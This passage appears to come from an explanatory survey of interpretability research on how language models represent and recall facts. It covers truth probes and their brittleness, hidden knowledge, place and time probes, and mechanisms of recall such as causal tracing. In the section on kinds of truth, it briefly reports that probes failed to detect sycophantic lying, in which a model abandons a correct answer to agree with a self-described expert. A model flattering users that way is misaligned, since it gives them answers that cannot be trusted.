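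Burns and colleagues had already found a way to do without labels, which they described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two must be right, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that minimises

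$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistent probabilities. The second stops a probe from satisfying the formula by outputting 0.5 every time. But neither term refers to truth, so any feature that takes opposite values for the two answers would satisfy the formula equally well. The method removes the most obvious such feature, the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true".

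In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used statements labelled true or false and concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly. The direction of their simplest probe is the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones, so it needs no fitting. They also reported that changing the hidden states affected how the models treated statements.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why a program trained to predict text might separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so distinguishing the two kinds of text helps a model predict what comes next. When they trained a one-layer model on such data, it memorised individual facts within a few steps and learned to separate true from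 false only much later.

Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised the best-known objection when they found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements with "not" inserted. A probe that has learned to detect names that belong together will correctly score "Paris is in France" as true, but it will also score "Paris is not in France" as true.

### Unfamiliar wording

The most direct test of whether this kind of knowledge is skin deep comes from Meta and the University of Zurich. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, took true and false statements, changed how they were written while trying to preserve the meaning, and measured how well probes could still separate them. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, on four datasets:

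- Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, called True-False
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects
- OpenBookQA, which needs some reasoning about elementary facts
- TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions

For the last three, they joined each question to one of its possible answers.

They changed the statements in five ways. They made one to five random typing errors, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged the words into the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"), machine-translated the text into French and Spanish, or negated it. They then measured how unfamiliar the new wording was to a model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token:

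$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training text is public, the versions with higher perplexity also shared fewer six-word sequences with that text.

Earlier studies had trained a probe on ordinary statements and tested it on unusual ones. If it failed, the probe could have learned the wrong thing. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each altered version and tested it on statements altered in the same way. When such a probe fails, it is more likely because the hidden states no longer separate true from false, at least at the position and layer the probe reads. Haller and colleagues used a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), a method that doesn't look inside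 the model. P(True) asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies.

On the original True-False statements, all three methods scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the other datasets, the neural-network probe started lower, at 0.75 or above. Scores then fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues express the fall as a slope, where a more negative number means a faster fall. These are the slopes for the neural-network probe on six of the ten models:

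| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| OLMo 7B | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

The slopes show that scores fell in most models, but not by how many AUROC points or how close to guessing the probes ended up. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1, so they must be on some other scale.

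The finding is also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. All four slopes for Gemma 3 4B are within one standard error of zero. This could mean its knowledge is robust, but a probe whose AUROC starts near 0.5 also gives a flat line because its AUROC has little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of sizes for this reason. The 70B model looks the most brittle, yet P(True) became slightly more robust with size. Large models usually have lower perplexity on text, so their perplexities cover a narrower range, and the same loss of AUROC gives a steeper slope.

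This could also affect the comparison of topics. Questions on US history had low perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B and a steep slope (−1.80), while questions on electrical engineering had high perplexity and a shallow slope (−0.20). Haller and colleagues infer that more training text on a topic doesn't make the model's knowledge of it more robust. But the probe for electrical engineering started at just 0.64, and the history questions were about ten times as long.

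On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the probe's score started higher but fell at least as steeply, with a slope of −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. So a correct answer to the usual wording doesn't guarantee a robust internal state. But the experiment only checked the model's answers to the original questions, not the altered ones, so it can't show that the model still had the fact when the probe failed.

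### How much of the fall comes from damaged text

A typing error can change a statement's meaning as well as its spelling. One wrong letter turns Iran into Iraq, and two extra letters turn Austria into Australia, but the altered statement keeps its original true-or-false label. Haller and colleagues placed errors at random and did not measure how well people could judge whether the altered statements were true. If people would also struggle, part of the drop in performance has nothing to do with how the model stores facts.

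Another part may come from trouble recognising names. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to read a place's location from its name, and the probes did worse when the name was in capitals. They suggest that capitals interfere with how the early layers assemble a name from its tokens. A misspelling also breaks a name into unusual tokens. But putting ten random tokens in front of an intact name lowered the probes' performance even more, which looks like real fragility.

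The choice of layer could also exaggerate the fall. Haller and colleagues picked the best layer for the original statements and read the altered ones at the same layer. If a model needs a few more layers to process garbled text, the information might appear in later layers, which they did not check.

Damaged names can't explain every drop in scores, because Yoda's word order leaves names intact and scores still fell in line with perplexity. Translation into French lowered scores more than perplexity would predict, since the translated statements had no higher perplexity than the originals. Some of the machine translations may be wrong, but most simple sentences about cities and animals should keep their meaning in French. These two results are the best evidence in the study that the internal signal of truth depends on wording. Models' answers may depend less on wording, as Nishida and colleagues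 found that changing a name's spelling or punctuation rarely altered them.

### Negation, counting and the choice of layer

Negation was the exception, changing neither perplexity nor the scores of Haller and colleagues' internal probes. They conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained probe rather than in the model. Their test can't establish this, because if every statement contains "not", a new probe can do just as well without any information about truth. It can detect names that belong together, as before, and learn to label statements containing them as false.

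The better test is to train a probe on plain statements and apply it to negated ones. Poulis and colleagues did this at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion weights. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, probes that were almost perfect on plain statements scored close to 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because they labeled nearly all the true ones false and the false ones true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

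Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in the hidden states lay along a direction that flips with "not" and how much along one that doesn't. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7, and about 33% each at layer 12. In later layers, the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. The model seems to represent first whether the names fit together and, a few layers later, what the sentence asserts about them. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore holds for probes that read early layers, but not for probes that read middle layers.

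Truth directions became much less reliable when a statement required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such lists reached 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. The model has learned where these cities are, so the difficulty lies in combining the facts. The harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the drop.

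Even the wording of the prompt changed the truth direction. With the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question.

### Different kinds of truth

Two directions can look unrelated and still sort statements in much the same way. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why. Hidden states in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions but vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them, and differences between two probes along the remaining dimensions hardly affect their scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each dimension by how much the states vary, using their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

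$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one dataset would work on another ($R^2 = 0.98$). The ordinary angle between the probes was a much worse predictor ($R^2 = 0.56$), so the two directions that Poulis and colleagues found to be nearly perpendicular may be less different than their angle suggests.

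Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction (Frodo carried the One Ring) and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But all of them scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind. They conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of data may find a narrow one.

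The failure on sycophancy matters more for lie detection than for factual knowledge, because the sycophancy label marks whether a model has abandoned its first answer, which may have been wrong. These results also don't address the concern raised by Haller and colleagues, because the statements varied in subject but not in spelling or word order.

The study also tested whether a model uses these directions. Ying and colleagues added them to the computation at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and asked it 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds by about 5%. The general direction lowered the odds by about 7%. The effects were smallest where the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability, so adding the directions mostly strengthened answers that were already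 right. A direction that is excellent for detecting truth may therefore play little part in how the model produces true answers.

### Judging a model's own answers

Users want to know whether the model's own answer is right, which is harder to detect than whether a prepared statement is true. Correct answers may be shorter than wrong ones, for example, and a probe can learn to detect length instead of correctness. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They had three models with 2 to 3 billion weights answer trivia questions, then added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe had to detect whether the added word was appropriate. They put each word after half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer nor the word alone could show whether the two matched.

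They trained small neural networks as probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others without further training. The table compares their AUROC with that of ordinary probes, which learn directly from answers marked right or wrong:

| Model | HaluEval, added word | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, added word | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
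| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The method transferred better in five of six cases. Its balancing doesn't fully rule out shortcuts, though, because a neural network can combine the answer with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after a short answer and "False" after a long one will be right 70% of the time without any information about the facts. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. Success on new datasets is stronger evidence, because the link between length and correctness may differ there.

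Even the best of these scores, 0.74, is modest. It means that the probe ranks a wrong answer above a correct one about a quarter of the time. Larger models may well do better, since other work suggests that they separate true statements from false ones more cleanly.

### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

If a probe can recognise a correct answer, a model may hold knowledge that its own output fails to show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and define it in terms of ranking. For one question, take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and count how often some score puts the correct one higher:

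$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, including those of its reply when asked whether an answer is true. Internal scores can use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than any external one.

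They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B's candidates scored as follows:

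| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

The probabilities rank three of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight. The model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

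Across all three models and four types of question, the probe beat every external score, with an average relative advantage of 40%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because asking Llama whether an answer was true already worked quite well. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model had never generated above every wrong one.

This lowers the models' accuracy in practice. When they chose the most probable token at each step, 21.2% of their answers were right. Picking the answer with the highest probe score out of 1,000 samples raised that to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates when it was missing raised it to 32.0%, so the probe could often have chosen the right answer if it had been among the samples.

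Some of these successes could be luck. With four wrong candidates and two right ones, as in the Volvo example, a random order puts both right answers on top once in 15 tries. Success on a question with hundreds of wrong candidates is far better evidence. Luck can't explain the higher average $K$, but guessing might explain some of it. A probe trained on two thousand questions about the same four relations could learn to guess, as BERT did in Cao and colleagues' tests. It might, for instance, favour a manufacturer whose name appears in the question. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing relations whose answers are hard to guess. Repeating the test with the subject hidden would show how much guessing remains.

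The models were also small and answered without thinking, which might have recovered some of the hidden answers.

A looser method gives far more dramatic figures. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked for correct answers among a model's most probable next tokens. Llama 3 8B ranked a correct token first for 17.2% of questions in one dataset and in the top five for 57.9%. But they counted a token as correct if it shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "the" would count as correct when the answer was "Netherlands".

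### Maps of place and time

The probes so far give a single score for true or false. Gurnee and Tegmark tried to read the content of facts, in the form of coordinates and dates. They gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people, artworks and news headlines, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear formula that predicts latitude and longitude, or a date. The table shows $R^2$ on names that the probe had not seen, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always giving the average:

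| Names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Small neural networks did little better than the linear formula. Adding a question about the place's latitude and longitude made almost no difference, so the models apparently compute a place's location whenever they process its name.

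The probe could still score well if the hidden state recorded only which country a place is in. It could learn each country's location from its training data and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the correct spot, which would be 0.5 for random predictions. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to the others but at the wrong coordinates. The model's states thus seem to hold more than which country each place is in, although the probe supplies part of the map by converting them into degrees. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a New York borough, the error was 0.43, not much better than random.

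They also found single neurons that track place or time, and tested whether one of the time neurons affects what Llama 2 7B writes. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values. Changing the value changed the decade the model predicted for all three works. This is direct evidence that the model can use such information, though only from three examples.

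A model trained on text alone can apparently learn a rough map of the world, probably because people write about neighbouring places together. Browning and LeCun had listed maps among the kinds of knowledge that language can't supply. A street plan of New York is much harder to recover from text than a world map, and Vafa and coworkers' taxi-route model also got the city's streets wrong.

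## How a model recalls a fact, step by step

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that could predict a place's location from the hidden state at the last token of its name. Many names end in the same token and start out with the same vector there, so the model's layers must add the location. To answer a question about the place, the model must also move the right piece of information to the end of the prompt. Researchers have studied both steps, mostly in small open models, by examining what the weights respond to and interfering with the computation while it runs.

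### MLPs as key-value memories

In a standard transformer, the MLP holds about two thirds of each layer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these weights work as a memory. Written out neuron by neuron, an MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

For each neuron $i$, the vector $k_i$ from the first matrix is called the key, and the vector $v_i$ from the second matrix is called the value. In the model studied, $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. If the input $x$ points in much the same direction as a key, the layer adds a large multiple of that neuron's value to the residual stream. Otherwise it adds little or nothing. The key therefore detects a pattern in the input, and the value is what the layer adds when that pattern is present.

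The experimenters sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. Most patterns in the lower layers concerned wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while patterns concerning a topic, such as television shows, were more common in the upper layers.

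To interpret the values, they multiplied each one by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that came next in the text that most strongly activated the corresponding key. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. Most values therefore could not be interpreted this simply.

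A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output was not the top word for any of its individual values. So if an MLP is a memory, its output usually combines many entries rather than retrieving just one.

### Storing several facts in one matrix

A matrix can also hold facts that do not belong to individual neurons. In a linear associative memory, each fact has a key vector for its subject and a value vector for its attribute. Multiplying each value by its transposed key gives a matrix, and the memory $W$ is the sum of these matrices:

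$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k_j = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

The second formula gives the result of looking up subject $j$. If all keys have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), $k_i \cdot k_j$ is 1 for the matching fact and 0 for every other fact, so the memory returns exactly $v_j$.

Take two facts, France–Paris and Italy–Rome, and let the output consist of a score for Paris and a score for Rome. The value for Paris is then $(1, 0)$ and the value for Rome is $(0, 1)$. With the orthogonal keys $(0.8, -0.6)$ for France and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Italy, the memory is

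$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & -0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $W$ by the key for France gives $(1, 0)$, which is Paris and nothing else.

Now suppose that the key for France is $(1, 0)$ instead, so that it overlaps with the key for Italy: $k_{\text{France}} \cdot k_{\text{Italy}} = 0.6$. The same construction gives

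$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W k_{\text{France}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Paris still has the highest score, but Rome now gets a score of 0.6. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and it can add up. Suppose a memory for currencies contains Austria, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, and Austria's key overlaps by 0.6 with each of the other two. Looking up Austria gives the euro a score of 1 and the Swiss franc a score of 1.2, because Switzerland and Liechtenstein each contribute 0.6. The memory therefore returns the franc, even though it also contains the correct answer.

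Solving for the matrix $W$ that gives the right output for every key prevents overlapping keys from interfering. But this works for arbitrary facts only if no key is a weighted sum of the others, and at most $d$ vectors of length $d$ can meet that condition.

### How many facts such a memory can hold

With $d$ orthogonal keys, a matrix of $d^2$ weights stores only $d$ facts, but accepting some interference allows far more. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a memory with random keys can store roughly $d^2$ facts, up to logarithmic factors, if each has a different answer. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, that raises the limit from 4,096 facts towards 17 million.

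Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, positively or negatively. The overlap between keys and the overlap between answers are each about this size, so each unrelated fact changes a given wrong answer's score by about their product, $1/d$. Because the signs are random, the changes from $N$ facts partly cancel and add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$ rather than $N/d$. Their total stays well below the correct answer's score of 1 until $N$ approaches $d^2$.

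The calculation fails when many facts share an answer, as in the currency example, because their contributions to that answer no longer have the extra factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A non-linear function can help. In the MLP memory that Nichani and colleagues construct, the output depends on a power of the overlap. The fourth power of 0.6 is 0.13, so the Swiss franc's score would drop from 1.2 to 0.26 and the memory would again return the euro for Austria.

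They also proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question about a set of invented facts if it has enough attention weights or enough MLP weights. When they trained such models, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and models could make up for a smaller MLP with more attention weights. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLPs still store facts. The proof also means that we can't tell from the mathematics alone which weights a real model uses to store facts.

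Another possibility is that the MLP stores almost nothing. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can store a subject's attributes in the subject's own starting vector. A person's vector is then like a row of blocks, one for the birthplace, one for the employer and so on, and the MLP only has to select the block that the question is about. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a vector length and MLP width proportional to $R \log N$ are enough.

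The facts still take up space, because the table of starting vectors has a row for every subject and so grows with the number of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of weights is similar, but the facts are now in the table instead of the MLP. To check that trained models learn this solution, they taught a one-layer transformer up to 16 random attributes for each of 4,096 subjects. They then froze the MLP, invented new facts and computed new subject vectors to encode them. The MLP answered many questions about these facts without any training on them, so it must have learned to select attributes rather than to store particular ones.

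When the vectors were too short for the number of facts, 78% to 84% of the model's errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a birthplace instead of an employer. The rate expected by chance is 0.37%.

A real model can't keep every person's attributes in the starting vectors, because most names are made of several tokens that also occur in other names. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that the two accounts fit together. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes and add them to its hidden state, and later layers could select the one that answers the question.

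### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to find which hidden states matter for an answer. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose next word should be "Seattle", it works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state.
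2. Run it again, but add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but replace the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one. Let the model finish from there.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" returns.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every token and every layer.

The effect of a state is the probability of the answer with that state restored, minus its probability in the noisy run. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state could recover nearly half of that loss.

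States with large effects clustered at two sites. The late site is at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, as expected, since the model is about to produce the answer there. The early site, which was a surprise, is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP output at this site recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the late site, attention mattered more.

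A large effect at the early site has two possible explanations. The restored state may already contain "Seattle", or it may only identify the Space Needle, so that later layers can look up the city. To distinguish these, Meng and colleagues restored a state while fixing the later MLPs at that token to their noisy outputs. Restoring a state from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from higher layers helped about as much as before. The low-layer states evidently depend on the middle MLPs, while the higher-layer states already include what those MLPs add. Fixing attention to its noisy outputs did not have this effect.

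They concluded from this that the middle MLPs take in a subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They treated the second matrix of the MLP as a linear associative memory, and tested this idea by writing new facts into that matrix.

The early site also appears in models that don't process text from left to right. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated causal tracing on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, in which every token can draw on the whole text in both directions. They compared each with a left-to-right model of similar size and found the same two sites in all four. Processing order could have explained the early site, since a left-to-right model first has the complete name at the subject's last token. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right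 model and may have inherited its sites, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so its results are stronger evidence that the early site doesn't depend on that order.

In the diffusion models, restoring states at the early site recovered less of the answer, and the effect was spread over more places, even for facts the models predicted with equal confidence. Park and Jo conclude that recall is more distributed in these models. It is unclear why the last token of the subject would be especially important in a model that can attend to the whole name from any position.

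### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states matter but gives little detail about what they contain. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, filled in much of this for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For "Beats Music is owned by", to which the answer is "Apple", the process runs roughly as follows:

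1. Attention heads in the early layers combine the tokens of the subject at its last token, "Music".
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state there.
3. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention heads in the upper layers use this information to extract "Apple" from the hidden state at "Music".

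Researchers usually call this a three-stage account, counting the first two steps together as enrichment of the subject.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for enrichment by multiplying the hidden state at the subject's last token by the output matrix and listing the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. When they set the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that token, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered the share by less than 30%.

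The MLPs add loose associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Any of these words would count as an attribute if it appeared in the Wikipedia passages, whether or not it was true of Sukarno. Multiplying by the output matrix is also a rough way to interpret the network's intermediate states, especially in early layers.

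The researchers blocked the last token's attention to other tokens, over several neighbouring layers at a time, to find out when information reaches the end of the prompt. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 35–45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drop in later layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to arrive before information about the subject, including in prompts that put the relation first.

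In 68.2% of the questions, the attention part of at least one layer in GPT-2 XL produced an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer. The figure for MLPs was 31.3%. On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state and first in the attention update, which suggests that the heads select an attribute rather than copy the most prominent word at the subject. In nearly a third of the questions, however, no attention update had the answer on top, although the model got all of them right.

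Some attention heads also seem to store facts. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of a single head linked a subject token to the answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The balance between attention and MLPs may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention than in MLPs.

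Even where the account holds, it describes a typical route rather than the only one. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* that models could also recall most of the tested facts through a different set of layers.

This account helps explain why a model can lose a fact when the subject's name changes. If the MLPs look up attributes from the hidden state at the end of a name, the states for "Jack Back" and "David Guetta" must be similar enough for the MLPs to retrieve the same attributes.

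### Several contributions that add up

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that the extraction step in Pythia-2.8B is less tidy than one head taking a question as input and outputting the answer. The residual stream is a sum, and the step from its final state to the word scores is nearly linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head and MLP adds to each word's score. They also split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

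For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the score of "Italy":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs at the last token also raise the scores of many countries.

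Subject heads add information about the subject even when it is irrelevant to the question. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads likewise act regardless of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the output of the most important relation heads with their output for a different subject, average performance did not fall.

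Adding up such crude contributions can still give a confident answer. With invented scores, and ignoring all other words:

| Word | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 | 79% |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 | 11% |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 11% |

Italy would tie with Rome based on the subject alone and with Spain based on the relation alone. Only Italy gets support from both the subject and the relation, and softmax turns its lead into a high probability.

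This also suggests how a model produces a plausible wrong answer. If the subject contributes little, perhaps because the model has rarely encountered it, the relation still makes words of the right kind more likely, and the model names some country. Cao and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, whose answers often changed little when they hid the subject. Nichani and colleagues found that their small models went through a similar stage early in training, when their answers fitted the relation but did not depend on the subject.

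Chughtai and colleagues think this also partly explains the reversal curse, since training on "A is B" strengthens only the lookup at the tokens of A and the heads that extract B. They call this evidence indirect. Their main experiments cover a small, hand-written set of facts. They found similar mechanisms in a few other models, but in larger models the relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject.

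### Relations that a linear formula can reproduce

If the hidden state for Miles Davis already contains "trumpet", getting it out might not require a complicated computation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula per relation could replace all the layers between the enriched subject and the answer:

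$$o \approx \beta W_r s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final state from which the model produces its answer. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject of a relation $r$, such as "plays the instrument". Each entry of $W_r$ measures how much a small change in one number of $s$ would change one number of $o$, averaged over eight example subjects. This method underestimates how strongly $o$ responds to $s$, and the constant $\beta$ corrects for that.

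They then applied the formula to other subjects and measured its faithfulness, the share of cases in which its top word matched the model's. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for 48% of the 47 relations they tested, which ranged from facts to grammar and common sense. The formula did much worse when they used the subject's starting vector instead of its state in a middle layer, which is further evidence that the early layers add the attributes. They could also use the formula in reverse to work out how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar".

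For other relations, such as the head of a company, the model often answered correctly but the formula did not reproduce its answer. Recalling some facts evidently takes a more complicated computation than reading an attribute off the subject.

Rohweder and colleagues investigated the difference in OLMo 3 7B, a more recent open model. The formula matched the model's answer for 87.5% of countries when the relation was "capital city" and for 7.5% of people when it was "father". To explain this, they estimated a ranked list of words the model was ready to output about each subject after the prompt "… is known for", which doesn't mention any relation. The higher the model's answer to the actual question ranked in this list, the better the formula tended to work for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

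A formula works when the attribute is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. When the model wrote freely about a city, it mentioned the country 96% of the time, but when it wrote about a person, it mentioned the father 11% of the time. A formula also works better when there are few possible answers. For example, it works well for the gender of a name, which has only two options, even though few names are known for their gender.

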